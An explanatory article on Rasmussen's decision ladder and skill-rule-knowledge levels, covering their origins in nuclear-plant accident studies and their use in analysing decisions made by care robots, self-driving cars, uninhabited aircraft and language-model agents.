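# Decision ladders and skill-rule-knowledge levels for mapping the choices of autonomous systems

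## What a decision ladder is and how to read one

A decision ladder is a diagram of the steps between noticing that something needs doing and doing it. Analysts draw one to show what a person or machine has to find out, weigh and plan before acting in a recurring situation. Designers then use it to decide what information to supply, which steps to leave with people and which to hand to a machine.

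The decision ladder comes from Risø, a Danish nuclear research laboratory, where Jens Rasmussen headed a research programme in the electronics department. In the early 1960s the group worked on the reliability of reactor instruments. Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that the group learned to build extremely reliable hardware, but that accidents kept happening.

In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, Rasmussen (1969) reviewed 29 serious cases from nuclear sites and, for comparison, about a hundred aircraft accidents. Operators' wrong actions had started roughly three quarters of the nuclear cases, but a simple slip of the hand seemed to matter in only three. Most of the accidents began during unusual operations, such as a first start-up, an experiment or maintenance. In nearly all of them, Rasmussen judged, the operators could have corrected the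 problem if they had known what state the plant was in. The sample was small and the judgements were, by his own account, subjective, but the review shifted the focus from making operators more careful to understanding how they work out what is going on.

To understand that, Rasmussen needed a description of ordinary shifts as well as bad ones, because the accident records suggested that routine habits shaped what operators did in emergencies. He sketched one in *The human data processor as a system component* (1974), the founding report on the ladder. He started with a cruder model from the accident study and added verbal protocols, which are transcripts of people saying what they are doing and thinking as they work, in this case control-room operators starting up a power plant. The plant was apparently conventional, not nuclear, judging by the list of Risø field studies in Vicente (2001),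 *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*. Rasmussen called the result a working hypothesis that rested on "premature generalizations", but defended it because engineers were designing control-room displays all the time, whether or not they had a model. In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, Rasmussen (1976) redrew the figure and compared it to a ladder, with one leg going up for analysing the situation and the other coming down for planning the actions.

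### Up one leg and down the other

The diagram has two kinds of symbol, boxes and circles, which alternate. A box is an information-processing activity, such as observing or diagnosing. A circle is a state of knowledge, meaning what somebody knows after the activity. The wording has changed since the 1970s, so the table follows the version in Naikar's *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2010) and also gives Rasmussen's 1976 names for the circles.

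| Part of the ladder | Activity (box) | State of knowledge it leads to (circle) | Name of that circle in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising leg | Activation | Alert | Alert |
| Rising leg | Observe | Information | Set of observations |
| Rising leg | Identify | System state | System state |
| Top | Predict consequences | Options | Ambiguity |
| Top | Evaluate, in the light of goals | Chosen goal | Ultimate goal |
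| Top | Predict consequences, second pass | Target state | Goal state |
| Falling leg | Choose tasks and resources | Tasks and resources | Task |
| Falling leg | Plan procedure | Procedure | Procedure |
| Falling leg | Execute | None: the action itself | None |

Someone is driving to an appointment on a motorway when a red light comes on in the dashboard. This is activation, and it leaves the driver with an alert, the knowledge only that something needs attention.

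The driver then observes that the light is the engine-temperature warning, the gauge needle is near the top, the car smells of sweet coolant, and a sign shows the next exit is one mile away. These separate facts are the information.

Identifying the system state means working out what lies behind the observed facts. Here, the light, needle and smell together show that the engine really is overheating and the sensor is not at fault. Rasmussen thought this step was very poorly understood in real work. He listed several ways of doing it. A person may match the facts against remembered cases, trace the fault through the layout of the system, reason from cause to effect, or guess and then test the guess. How far to go depends on the purpose. An operator who wants to protect a plant has to know which balance is upset (for example, that more heat is entering than leaving), but can cut the power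 without knowing why. Finding the broken part comes later and is usually calmer work. Similarly, the driver can leave the leaking hose for the garage to find.

At the top of the ladder, two boxes form a loop. Predicting consequences gives the driver three options: drive on and probably wreck the engine, stop at once on the hard shoulder with lorries passing a metre away, or drive gently to the exit. Evaluating means comparing these options with the driver's goals, which are shown in a separate circle beside the box. The driver wants to arrive on time, keep the car in working order and keep everybody in it unhurt. No option serves all three goals, so the driver has to rank them, and puts the people's safety first and the engine second. A second pass through "predict consequences" turns the chosen goal into a target state, a condition that would satisfy it. Here, the target state is the car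 parked away from traffic with the engine off.

The driver then moves down the other side of the ladder. In choosing tasks and resources, the driver decides to "leave at the next exit, with the heater on full to carry some heat away from the engine". Next, the driver plans the procedure by putting the actions in order: heater up, signal, slow lane, ease off the accelerator, exit, park, ignition off. The last box is executing them. The circles on this side are easy to merge, but a map that merges them loses information, because a target state describes the world, a task describes a change that would bring that state about, and a procedure lists what the driver's hands and feet do.

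Readers should not take the order of the steps too literally. Rasmussen called it a very idealised description, in which activities may overlap in time and people may jump backwards as well as forwards. The driver who has identified overheating may well look at the gauge again. Naikar adds that experienced workers enter the ladder at different points and can travel it from right to left, for instance when they start from a task that is due and then check that the conditions for it hold. *Getting Past the Boxes* (2026), a blog commentary, warns that in diagrams of this family, boxes in a row suggest independent processes inside one head, each finishing before the next begins, and that such diagrams tend to leave out the situation in which the person is acting. It credits the ladder with an advantage over most of them because it has many different paths from perception to action.

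### The novice's route and the trained person's shortcuts

To put the steps in a fixed order, Rasmussen assumed that those between the first cue and the final action "can be identified as the steps a novice must necessarily take". A trained person's performance appears on the diagram as the same sequence with parts missing.

Learning to drive shows how conscious steps drop out with practice. In Rasmussen's illustration, the learner watches the speedometer, remembers to change gear at 30 miles an hour, releases the throttle, finds the clutch and thinks about each foot. Later, the driver hears that it is time to change gear, decides to, and does the rest automatically. Eventually, the driver plans a meeting on the way to work and returns attention to the road only when another car does something unexpected.

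The novice in the assumption is hypothetical. Rasmussen explained in the 1976 paper that he took the states of knowledge that typically came up in the protocols and arranged them in the order a novice would have to follow. Real beginners need not follow that order. A beginner with a checklist can go from recognising a condition straight to a procedure without thinking about goals, and the 1976 diagram includes that shortcut. It is safer to read the basic sequence as a list of what there is to know than as a prediction of how a beginner will behave.

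Rasmussen distinguished two kinds of shortcut. One, the shunt, runs from an activity to a state of knowledge further along the ladder. For example, a driver whose engine has overheated before glances at the dashboard and sees at once that it is overheating again. The driver goes straight from observing to knowing the system state, without collecting separate facts or working out what lies behind them. An operator who looks at a control panel and sees that it is time to open a valve takes a longer shunt, from observing to knowing the task.

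A leap runs from one state of knowledge to another by association, with no activity in between. When "it is overheating" makes a driver think "get off at the next exit", the driver goes from system state to task without comparing options or ranking goals. The 1976 diagram has labelled arrows for the typical shunts but none for the leaps, so readers have to add those themselves. The shortest path crosses the bottom of the ladder from activation to execution. Rasmussen labelled it the release of a preset response, as when a driver sees brake lights ahead and automatically brakes.

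In Rasmussen's account, a person reasons consciously at any step only after noticing some uncertainty in the state of knowledge just reached. Otherwise, the person either skips ahead or accepts that state and stops there. Skipping this reasoning saves a lot of time and effort, because conscious reasoning is slow and can hold only a few items at a time, while recognition takes in a whole pattern at once. However, a person who fails to notice a reason for doubt will also skip the reasoning when it is needed.

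### What the operators said

Most of what operators said in the transcripts belongs in the ladder's circles. They stated the plant's condition, the next task and what they were doing, but said very little about how they had arrived at any of it. Rasmussen found few numerical instrument readings, and operators typically made those when they had a prescribed value to compare them with. Operators hardly mentioned planning. They seemed to know what was going on and where to look, and they used the control panel to answer yes-or-no questions about what they already suspected.

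During the start-up of a power-plant boiler, the operator often perceived the plant state directly, stated the task and carried out a practised sequence of manipulations. This used only three of the ladder's many steps. In a common variation, the operator began near the end of the ladder, with a sense that it was time for a particular task, and then quickly checked whether the plant was in the right condition for it. If it was, the operator did the task and then checked that the plant had reached the expected state. If it wasn't, the operator began to identify the plant state more carefully.

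Rasmussen thought the boxes were missing because trained operators rely on processes they cannot put into words. He found this more reasonable than the other explanation, that people are bad at talking while they work. Two observations favour his view. The same operators described their reasoning in more detail when an unfamiliar sub-task turned up. Also, 40 protocols from electronics technicians hunting for faults, a job that involves more conscious search, contained plenty of detail about how the technicians worked. Neither observation rules out the other explanation, since an unfamiliar problem may also be easier to talk about. Either way, transcripts of skilled people at work are good evidence for the circles on a ladder but weak evidence for the boxes.

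### When the shortcut is wrong

A shortcut works as long as the cue that triggers it occurs in only one situation. Suppose the driver's temperature sensor has failed twice that winter. When the red light comes on, the driver blames the sensor again and keeps driving, but this time a hose is leaking. The driver's eyesight and knowledge of engines were fine, but the light matched a familiar state so closely that the driver felt no doubt and never asked what had caused it.

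Rasmussen worried most about operators making a routine leap in a situation that is not routine. He distinguished information that characterises a state from information that defines it. A few familiar signs are usually enough to characterise normal operation, and an operator who has seen them many times stops looking for others. In a rare and dangerous state, those signs may be exactly the same, and the operator would need a reading that never mattered before to tell the two states apart. The accident review had already found a version of this problem in reactor plants, where operators typically did not trust data that pointed to an infrequent but risky condition.

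Rasmussen described further ways for the sequence to fail even when the person does stop to think:

- The person investigates, but only to test a hunch, and so asks narrow questions that the wrong subset of facts can answer.
- The person asks the right questions and then cannot keep all the relevant facts in mind, especially under stress.
- The person lacks an adequate understanding of the system, or once had it and has let it fade.

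An operator who fails in one of these ways usually carries out a task that suits a different situation, which adds a second problem to the one the plant already had.

Analysts therefore cannot find these errors by studying the emergency task alone. The operator slips into another, well-practised sequence that passes through a similar state, so an analyst has to map several tasks on the same template and look for similar states. This is a strong reason to use the same ladder for every task. Rasmussen also concluded that retraining may not help. An experienced driver sent back to driving school after a crash to recite the rule about braking distances may gain nothing, because the driver already knows the rule but skips the step where it would apply. Rasmussen wanted displays that create uncertainty at the right moment and so push the operator up the ladder.

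In the same report he sketched how the need to climb the ladder varies with the job. The sketch plots how often a task comes up against its risk, and the curve falls as risk rises. At the frequent, low-risk end, operators make adjustments automatically and can usually undo a mistake. In less frequent jobs, such as calibrations or minor instrument faults, the operator recognises a plant condition from experience and pairs it with a practised response. Designers write instructions for tasks that are too rare and too important to leave to habit. At the rare, high-risk end, several faults coincide in a way no designer foresaw, and the operator has to improvise from a basic understanding of the plant, working consciously through several steps of the ladder. Rasmussen's later distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour makes much the same division.

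In Rasmussen's sketch, operators get the least practice in the kind of thinking that the most dangerous events require. They also tend to start from the most likely explanation, while a safety officer would want them to start from the worst one. But the curve is not drawn from data, and it depends on Rasmussen's stated assumption that dangerous events are rare in a well-designed plant. In much other work, dangerous tasks are common. A nurse may give high-risk drugs on every shift, for example, and an analyst who placed that task on the curve by its frequency would underestimate its danger.

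### From operators to machines

The ladder later became one tool within cognitive work analysis, a framework that describes demanding work by its constraints, meaning the limits within which people can act as they choose while the system still performs. Naikar sets out its five phases. Work domain analysis covers the surroundings of the work, including the system's purposes and physical resources. Control task analysis identifies what has to happen in known, recurring situations, regardless of who or what does it and how, and the decision ladder is its main tool. Strategies analysis compares different ways of carrying out the same activity. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers how the parties divide and coordinate the work. Worker competencies analysis covers human abilities and limits, using the taxonomy of skills, rules and knowledge. Control task analysis starts from situations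 that somebody can name in advance, which is an awkward limit because the ladder has its roots in accidents that nobody foresaw. An analyst can use a ladder to show that an operator in a strange situation will have to go over the top of the ladder, but not to list what that operator will need to know there. Designers use the map of the work domain for that.

Control task analysis does not specify who does the work, so it can include machines. Early on, Rasmussen described the operator as a data processor, though he admitted that people are far more than that, and he wanted designers to plan the processing done by the operator and the instruments as one system. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) wrote in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* that the decision functions on the ladder mark the boundary within which the behaviour of all agents, "including computers", can fall. They added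 that defining those functions does not imply that anyone reasons through them in the rational order. Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using the Decision-Ladder to Add a Formative Element to Naturalistic Decision-Making Research*, also consider the decision separately from the actor and the context.

The circles on the ladder stay the same when a self-driving car replaces the driver. Before the car leaves the motorway, someone or something must have established that the engine is overheating, that the sensor is working, that the passengers' safety matters more than their punctuality, and that there is a safe place to stop within reach. Software might establish all of this, or a passenger or remote operator might establish some of it. A care robot whose user refuses medication needs a different list, but an analyst can draw it up in the same way.

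A human driver acquires shortcuts through practice and may sense that something is odd and slow down. In a machine, an engineer has written the path from warning to response, or training has produced it, and the machine may have no equivalent of the doubt that sends a person up the ladder. For each shortcut, the analyst therefore has to establish in which situations the cue is reliable, and what will make the machine stop and look further when the cue appears in other situations.

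## Choosing the decision and collecting evidence for each step

*Two Methods for Control Task Analysis* notes that little has been written on how to carry out a control task analysis, and describes two ways to do one. Published studies nevertheless follow much the same order. The analyst chooses one decision in one kind of situation, defines where it starts and ends, writes each step without saying who performs it, fills in the states of knowledge, and then asks experts to correct the draft.

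### Choosing one decision

For a care robot that brings people their tablets, "handling medication" is too broad for one ladder, because it includes checking the stock, finding the person, offering the dose and reacting when the person says no. An analyst interested in refusals could choose "what to do when the person declines a dose that is due". The ladder would start when the person declines and end when someone or something has carried out the response. Whether the doctor prescribed the right dose is a separate decision. With these boundaries, the analyst may miss earlier causes of refusals, such as the robot always arriving in the middle of lunch.

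In a large system, the analyst first needs an overview. In *Designing safe and effective future systems*, Elix and Naikar (2008) analysed a planned uninhabited aircraft for maritime surveillance in Australia. They began with a grid called a contextual activity template. One side listed the phases of a mission, such as in the hangar, on the runway and en route. The other listed the functions the system would have to perform, such as planning the mission, navigating and identifying targets. They marked the phases in which each function could occur, then drew one ladder per function.

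Analysts can also narrow the choice by asking which decisions make the most difference. To help drivers save fuel, McIlroy and Stanton reviewed research and public advice in *Climbing Decision Ladders To Analyse Ecodriving* and found that gear changes and pedal use mattered most. They dropped gears, partly because they wanted a tool that would also work in electric cars, and settled on four activities: accelerating, slowing down when a full stop is likely, slowing down when it is less likely, and keeping a distance from the car in front. The first choice of boundaries is provisional, and in this case the four ladders became five after interviews with four experienced ecodrivers.

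Two studies of aircraft engine trouble set different boundaries for the decision being mapped. *Modelling and supporting flight crew decision-making during aircraft engine malfunctions* (Asmayawati and Nixon, 2019) splits the crew's response into three stages: regaining and keeping control of the aircraft, identifying the malfunction and choosing the checklists to secure the engine, and changing the flight plan. *Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off* uses a single ladder with a single goal, to land safely as soon as possible. The single ladder shows the whole emergency at once, but its tasks have to cover flying the aircraft, finding somewhere to land and talking to air traffic control. The three stages are probably easier to use for designing a specific display or piece of automation.

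Once the boundaries are in place, the analyst writes the steps without naming a person or a machine. "The nurse reads the chart" becomes "Which medicines are due?" Naikar's reason is that workers often avoid effective methods that take too much effort, so a description of what they currently do would leave those methods out. If the analyst records only what has to be done, a designer can still consider those methods and give the laborious part to a machine.

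### Evidence from people who already do the work

If people already make the decision, the analyst can interview them, watch them and read their manuals. Many interviewers use or adapt the Critical Decision Method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed to study unusual incidents. The interviewer takes an experienced person through one event and asks which cues mattered, which options existed, which ones the person considered and how the goals shifted.

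The answers fit the ladder well, and Naikar and colleagues have used adapted versions of the method to build ladders for military systems. Naikar also redrew one of Klein's firefighting cases as a ladder. The crew found an overturned truck in flames with a ruptured fuel tank. A second truck was fifty feet away, and a passer-by was rescuing the driver. The crew expected an explosion. They wanted to complete the rescue, put out the fire and block the traffic, and they decided to help with the rescue and call for more units. An analyst can easily sort an account like this into information, goals and tasks.

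Asmayawati and Nixon used the method with airline pilots who had experienced a real or simulated engine malfunction. They combined the interviews with operations manuals, training manuals and other guidance to produce generic ladders for the three stages. They then identified the steps and states of knowledge where errors were most likely, and proposed displays that would make better use of engine-monitoring data. Banks, Plant and Stanton (2020), in *Leaps and shunts*, interviewed six airline pilots about an engine oil leak and used the resulting ladder to suggest features for a decision aid.

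One remembered incident is too narrow a basis for a design. Jenkins and colleagues addressed this problem in their study of land combat identification, which means telling friend from enemy. As McIlroy and Stanton describe it, an expert first recounted a specific occasion, which gave a model of "typical" activity. The analysts then added other information the expert could have used, and whatever might matter in similar situations, to produce a "prototypical" model. No single decision uses everything in that model. For a machine, the additions matter more than the original account, because an engineer who works from one incident will build a system that can handle only that incident.

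Jenkins and colleagues also added two diagrams to the ladder. One links pieces of information to system states and system states to options. For the overheating car on the motorway, lines would run from the warning light, the needle and the smell to "the engine is overheating", and from there to stopping on the hard shoulder or driving gently to the exit. A designer can follow the lines to see which conclusions become doubtful when a piece of information is missing. The other diagram groups the elements by location, with the light and needle on the dashboard, the smell in the cabin and the exit sign at the roadside. If the car drives itself, the designer can see from this grouping that it needs another way to detect the smell.

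Hardly anyone can describe a very rare event from memory, so researchers in the dual engine failure study asked eight airline pilots what they would do if birds struck both engines at about 2,800 feet, as happened to the aircraft that landed on the Hudson River in 2009. None of the eight had lost both engines in real flight, and only two had in a simulator. The researchers followed the procedure of Jenkins and colleagues and set the goal first. A second researcher then worked through the transcripts independently, and a pilot with more than ten years' experience reviewed the ladder. The pilot found it largely accurate but regrouped the tasks under the training rule "aviate, navigate, communicate" and listed the detailed steps separately as procedures.

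The interviews produced a useful finding that cockpit displays do not compare the damage to the two engines, so a crew might shut down the one that could have helped them more. But the pilots' answers were hypothetical, and they reflect what pilots have learned to say about an emergency at least as much as what they would do. A reviewer with the same training is unlikely to notice where the two differ.

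Observation helps with work that people do every day. For *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021), researchers interviewed ten aerospace inspectors in three ways, because a general interview brings out explicit knowledge but misses much of what skilled people do without thinking. They also shadowed inspectors silently, then made more focused observations. They noted what information the inspectors took in, what their decisions depended on and where they departed from the written procedure. These departures are especially important because a machine built from the manual alone will lack them.

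### When there is nothing to observe yet

Designers cannot watch people use a system that does not exist yet. Elix and Naikar argue that designers also cannot simply prescribe its tasks, because people invent new ways of working once they have a new system, and nobody knows in advance what the goals will be in an unforeseen situation. With cognitive work analysis, designers avoid both problems by studying how the work *can* be done.

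Naikar, Moylan and Pearce had tried this in 2006 on an airborne early-warning and control aircraft, a flying radar and command post that Australia planned to acquire. They decided against filling in the ladders with information-processing activities, which belong in strategies analysis, or with states of knowledge, which are infinite in number and depend on the situation. Because they had no settled method, they entered sources of information in some places and tasks in others, and readers had to infer many of the decisions.

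For the surveillance aircraft, Elix and Naikar wrote a question at each state of knowledge so that they didn't have to list every possible answer. For example, "What are the weather conditions?" covers every kind of weather an aircraft might meet, which nobody could list in full. The answer on the day is the state of knowledge. The method also suits experts who, like Rasmussen's operators, say little about how they reason.

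They filled in the ladder in the order below, which differs from the order in which a decision-maker would go through the steps. The examples come from the function "fly and navigate".

| State of knowledge | How to find the entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | State the purpose and the constraints on achieving it | To get to the required destination safely and efficiently |
| System state | Ask what someone must assess to achieve the goal | What is the effect of the weather on the aircraft's performance? |
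| Information | Ask which facts would answer each system-state question | What are the weather conditions? |
| Alert | Pick out information that would need immediate attention | Is there a threat to the aircraft's safety? |
| Options | Find states that would block the goal, and ask what could change them | Is it possible to reposition the aircraft? |
| Chosen goal | Ask which constraint comes first in this situation | Is getting to the required destination safely my chosen goal? |
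| Target state | Rephrase each option with "should" | Should the aircraft be repositioned? |
| Task | Ask what achieving each target state requires | Where can the aircraft be positioned to get there safely and efficiently? |
| Procedure | Ask what steps the task needs | What steps are needed to implement the required speed and heading? |

The goal comes first because it determines what is relevant in the other steps. An analyst who starts with the information tends to record everything the instruments show and then has to remove what is irrelevant. Elix and Naikar found only two constraints, safety and efficiency, for any of the surveillance aircraft's functions. That is plausible for such an aircraft, but the list would be too short for a machine in somebody's home.

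The questions in a decision ladder are deliberately open-ended. In a decision-action diagram, an older kind of chart, a question such as "Is feeder balanced and steady?" has exactly three answers: yes, too high or too low. A ladder question can also have the answer "not sure" or "yes, if the wind drops". The ladder therefore accommodates surprises better, but it gives more work to the engineer who must eventually program a response.

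Elix and Naikar acknowledged that their method still needed validation, though they were already using the ladders to design the new aircraft's team. They had interviewed the crew of an existing patrol aircraft and taken part in engineering workshops for the new one. People who fly a crewed aircraft can spot a missing question about weather or fuel, but they are less able to say what will go wrong when nobody is on board.

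Many autonomous systems fall between the two cases. The care robot may not exist yet, but nurses deal with refused tablets every day. The analyst can learn from nurses what anyone handling a refusal has to find out, then write this as questions that do not assume a nurse will answer them.

### When a machine makes the decision

For a machine that already makes decisions, the analyst works from specifications, code, logs, the developers and the people it affects. The specification is often the best evidence of the goals, because developers set out there what they intended. In the code, the analyst can see the branches engineers actually wrote, although a trained model has few readable branches. Logs are good evidence of what information the system had before it acted, but only for situations that have already come up, and only in the detail somebody chose to record. For example, a care robot's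 log might contain "dose not taken" both for a person who refused and for a person who was asleep. Developers can explain why they set a threshold where they did and which options they left out.

The people affected by a system know things that its developers don't. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), researchers asked workers in healthcare, finance and management how they and an AI system divided decisions. The workers also demonstrated typical inputs, outputs and follow-up actions, and a demonstration is harder to tidy up than a verbal account. The researchers found that workers could remain accountable for outcomes even though the authority to decide had shifted to the system, which a log might not show.

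People write many of the procedures for agents built on language models in ordinary prose, which gives analysts a new kind of source. A "skill" is one such document, which an agent loads when a task calls for it. In *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) extracted the decision points from 1,072 public skills to find choices that a small, fast model could make in place of a large, expensive one. A language model read each skill three separate times, each time listing the decision points with their options and a word-for-word quotation as evidence for each. A program checked that every quotation occurred in the text. The researchers then merged the three lists and, for choices between fixed options, kept only those that appeared in at least two.

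They sorted the resulting 17,865 decision points into three kinds, which are easiest to see in one of their test cases, an agent shopping for a navy fleece-lined coat under $90:

- Deterministic decisions (21.3%) need only structured data and ordinary code, such as checking that the price is below $90.
- Enumerable decisions (64.5%) require the agent to read something and pick from a limited set of options, such as whether a listing really is for a women's winter coat.
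- Open-ended decisions (14.2%) have no list of options, such as what to type into the search box.

A decision can be hard even when it has only a few options. In about 65% of the enumerable decisions, the agent had to infer the answer from context. On simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 96.3% of the time when the large model made these choices and 40.3% when the small model made all of them. Li and colleagues always included "none of the above" as an option, and it was the right answer in 6.7% of their labelled examples, so the lists were sometimes incomplete.

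They also had agents carry out tasks, matched the records to the decision points, and copied out the user messages and tool outputs that came before each choice, leaving out the agent's reasoning. A small model trained on these real situations chose the reference answer in 83.8% of new cases, compared with 65.0% for the same model trained on more than three times as many examples with situations made up by a language model. Real tool output is terse and often cut short, while the invented situations read like neat summaries. An analyst who tests a ladder on imagined cases will probably have the same problem.

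This method produces a list of choices, but an analyst still has to work out the goals and system states behind them. It also finds only the choices that a skill's author wrote down. Li and colleagues left out choices that depend on preference, and used only skills that an agent could carry out offline without a live person. A robot's choice about what to do when someone refuses a tablet would be excluded on both grounds, so an analyst studying it would still need to talk to people.

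### Mistakes in the draft

An analyst can spot several common errors from the wording alone. The tests for mixed goals, options that include a method, misplaced information and irrelevant information come from Elix and Naikar. The other tests follow from the meanings of the ladder's parts.

| Error | How it shows | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step names a device or person | It makes no sense if someone or something else takes over | "The camera sees an empty cup" | "Has the person taken the tablets?" |
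| A state written as an action | Nobody can say whether it is true at a given moment | "Stop the car" | "The car is parked away from traffic" |
| Two decisions on one ladder | The goals differ in kind, and some information serves only one of them | "Respond to the refusal" and "keep tablets in stock" | Draw two ladders |
| An option includes the method | It contains a place or a series of steps | "Is it possible to reposition the aircraft by descending to 2,000 feet?" | Cut everything after "aircraft" and deal with it under task and procedure |
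| Information entered as a system state | One kind of fact is enough to answer it | "What is the wind speed?" | Move it to information |
| Irrelevant information | No system-state question needs it | Everything on the map display | Keep what the goal requires |
| One occasion drawn as every occasion | Each circle allows only one answer | "The person was confused" | "Does the person understand what the tablets are for?" |

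Distinguishing information from system state is partly a matter of judgement, because the distinction depends on the system and the purpose of the analysis. Target states are also easy to get wrong. Elix and Naikar's question, "Should the aircraft be repositioned?", is about an action. A better question for a machine is "Should the aircraft be clear of the storm?", which is about the world, because a machine can complete a manoeuvre perfectly while the aircraft remains in the storm.

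The analyst needs a reviewer whose experience of the work differs from that of the people who supplied the first draft. Such a reviewer can spot missing questions, which checking the wording will not reveal. A nurse might notice that the ladder has no question about whether the tablets make the person feel sick, and the person taking them certainly would.

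## Deciding whether a step is skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based

A corrected ladder shows what a person or machine has to establish before acting, but not how much thinking each step takes. It has the same box for a nurse who knows at a glance why a patient is pushing the tablets away and for one who needs ten minutes to work it out. To record the difference, analysts classify each step as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based, the three levels of behaviour (SRK) that Rasmussen set out in 1983. The level affects what information a designer has to supply and, for a machine, what kinds of unexpected situation it can handle.

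### What controls behaviour at each level

Skill-based behaviour, such as cycling or signing a name, runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention, and people usually can't explain how they do it. Rasmussen noted that the senses are too slow to correct fast movements one error at a time. The body instead works ahead from an internal model of how the surroundings move, and the senses mostly keep that model up to date. Simple error correction, where a person sees how far off something is and reduces the gap, occurs mainly in slow, precise work such as drawing. Conscious thought may still adjust the whole performance, for example when a driver remembers that the road is icy.

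In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule that sets the order of practised actions. The person may have found the rule by experience, learned it from a colleague, read it in a manual or worked it out earlier. People often apply a rule without thinking about the goal, as when a cook follows a recipe without considering why the dough has to rest. They can usually state the rules they use.

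Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person has to set a goal, think of different plans and test them against that goal, either by trying them or by using a mental model to predict their effects. A mental model is an understanding of how the parts of the system affect one another. The name "knowledge-based" is slightly misleading, because skill-based and rule-based behaviour also require knowledge in the ordinary sense. Here "knowledge" means reasoning from an understanding of how things work.

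Rasmussen also distinguished the levels by how a person takes in information:

- A signal is a continuous quantity that guides a movement directly.
- A sign is an indication that sets off or modifies a prepared action.
- A symbol stands for a property or relation that the person can reason with.

His example is a meter that shows the flow through a pipe. An operator who keeps the needle on a mark by constantly adjusting a valve is using the reading as a signal. If the valve is shut and the needle still shows a flow, the operator may recognize this as the cue to recalibrate the meter, which makes the reading a sign. If the needle shows the same flow after recalibration, the operator may start to reason about the pipe and the valve and suspect a leak, which makes the reading a symbol. The level depends on what the operator expects and intends, so an analyst cannot tell it from the display.

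Rasmussen illustrated the difference between signs and symbols with testimony to the US Congress from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. Cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, but the gauge for the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit, showed a high level. One operator, Frederick, testified that he took this to mean there was too much water in the system. He treated the high level as a sign, interpreting it according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that designers had anticipated. If he had treated it as a symbol, he could have asked what else might raise the level while water was leaving the circuit.

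Another operator, Faust, said the crew had been trying to work out which of several procedures to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening. They were thinking consciously and under great pressure, but much of that thinking was a search for a rule. Conscious effort alone is therefore poor evidence of knowledge-based behaviour. Rasmussen considered the switch from signs to symbols difficult, and people who believe the right procedure exists have good reason to keep looking for it.

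### Why the levels overlap

Rasmussen described the boundary between skill and rule as indistinct and dependent on a person's training and attention. He also noted under his diagram that the levels are not alternatives and interact in ways the diagram shows only crudely. For example, someone who is following a rule and wants to make a correction partway through has to understand how the system is responding, which also takes knowledge-based reasoning.

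*Getting Past the Boxes* argues that all three levels shape a performance at once, at different speeds, and that the most serious misconception about the ladder is that each performance belongs to one level. For example, a guitarist's knowledge of a style determines which rules are relevant, the rules direct attention, and the fingers then respond automatically. A post on the same blog, *Revisualizing the Decision Ladder in Terms of Flow* (2026), redraws the levels as a river. General knowledge is the main stream, specialised areas such as music theory branch off it, and smaller branches carry rules of thumb for local conditions.

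If all three levels are always present, a single label can hide two of them. A mapper can still use a single label if it refers to the level that determines the outcome of interest. For example, a mapper who labels a robot's grip "skill-based" should also find out who set the limits on how hard it may squeeze. In a machine, the higher levels may exist only in the memory of an engineer who has since left the project.

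### Bands across the ladder, or three ways to do each step

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, draw the levels as horizontal bands. The bottom band is skill-based and contains activation and execution. The middle band is rule-based and covers working out the situation on the way up the ladder and choosing tasks on the way down. The top band is knowledge-based and covers comparing options with goals. The drawing makes it easy to see where they want people involved.

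An analyst can instead treat the levels as three ways of performing any step. Kilgore and St-Cyr's SRK inventory (2006) is a table built on this idea, with a row for each information-processing step and a column for each level. This approach fits better with cognitive work analysis, where Naikar assigns the ladder and the SRK taxonomy to separate phases. An analyst who draws the ladder before anyone has decided who will perform a step, or how, can't yet know the step's level.

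The bands also conflict with the ladder's arrows. Knowledge-based behaviour follows the whole sequence, including observing and identifying, while rule-based behaviour takes shortcuts and skill-based behaviour goes straight from activation to execution. "Identify" is therefore sometimes part of knowledge-based behaviour, but the bands always place it in the middle band.

The choice matters for a step such as working out why a person is declining tablets. In the bands, this step is rule-based. Townsend and colleagues expect the robot to assess the situation by comparing what should happen after the medication alert with what is happening. That comparison can show that the person has not taken the tablets, but not why. An inventory would have three entries for the same step. In the table below, the nurse's behaviour is invented, and the last column applies design rules from *Healthcare information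 systems*, which lists the support people need at each level.

| Level | How a nurse might work out the reason | What the nurse needs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Notices a wince and slows down without thinking about it | A clear view of the face and a clear sound of the voice |
| Rule-based | Recognises a known pattern: the person refuses before breakfast but not after, so the tablets probably cause nausea | A cue that appears for this pattern and no other |
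| Knowledge-based | Finds that no usual reason fits, then connects a new prescription with a fall on Tuesday and a fear of getting dizzy | A record of medicines, symptoms and recent events, organised so that the nurse can find what bears on this refusal |

A designer who follows the bands has reason to build only the middle row. The robot would then assign every unfamiliar refusal to a familiar cause, much as Frederick did with the gauge. With the inventory, the designer has to decide what happens when no known pattern fits. This takes more work, because every step needs three entries and some, such as a skill-based way of ranking goals, will be hard to fill. Bands are good enough for summarising how one finished system works, but the inventory is better while the design is still open.

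### Where machines fit

Rasmussen's levels describe people, but Townsend and colleagues cite Sheridan (2017) for the view that automation has the same hierarchy. In their summary, standard feedback control corresponds to the skill level, adaptive control to the rule level, and artificial intelligence, deep learning and neural networks to the knowledge level. A feedback controller measures the gap between an actual and a desired value and acts to reduce it. An adaptive controller also changes its own settings as conditions change, like an autopilot that adjusts as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter.

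This scheme sorts machines by technique, whereas Rasmussen sorted behaviour by what controls it, so the two can place the same system at different levels. He regarded simple feedback as the exception in human skill. A neural network that turns camera images into smooth steering is much closer to what he meant by skill, yet the scheme puts it at the top. A chess program without any neural network can predict the consequences of possible moves and compare them, which is part of Rasmussen's description of the knowledge level.

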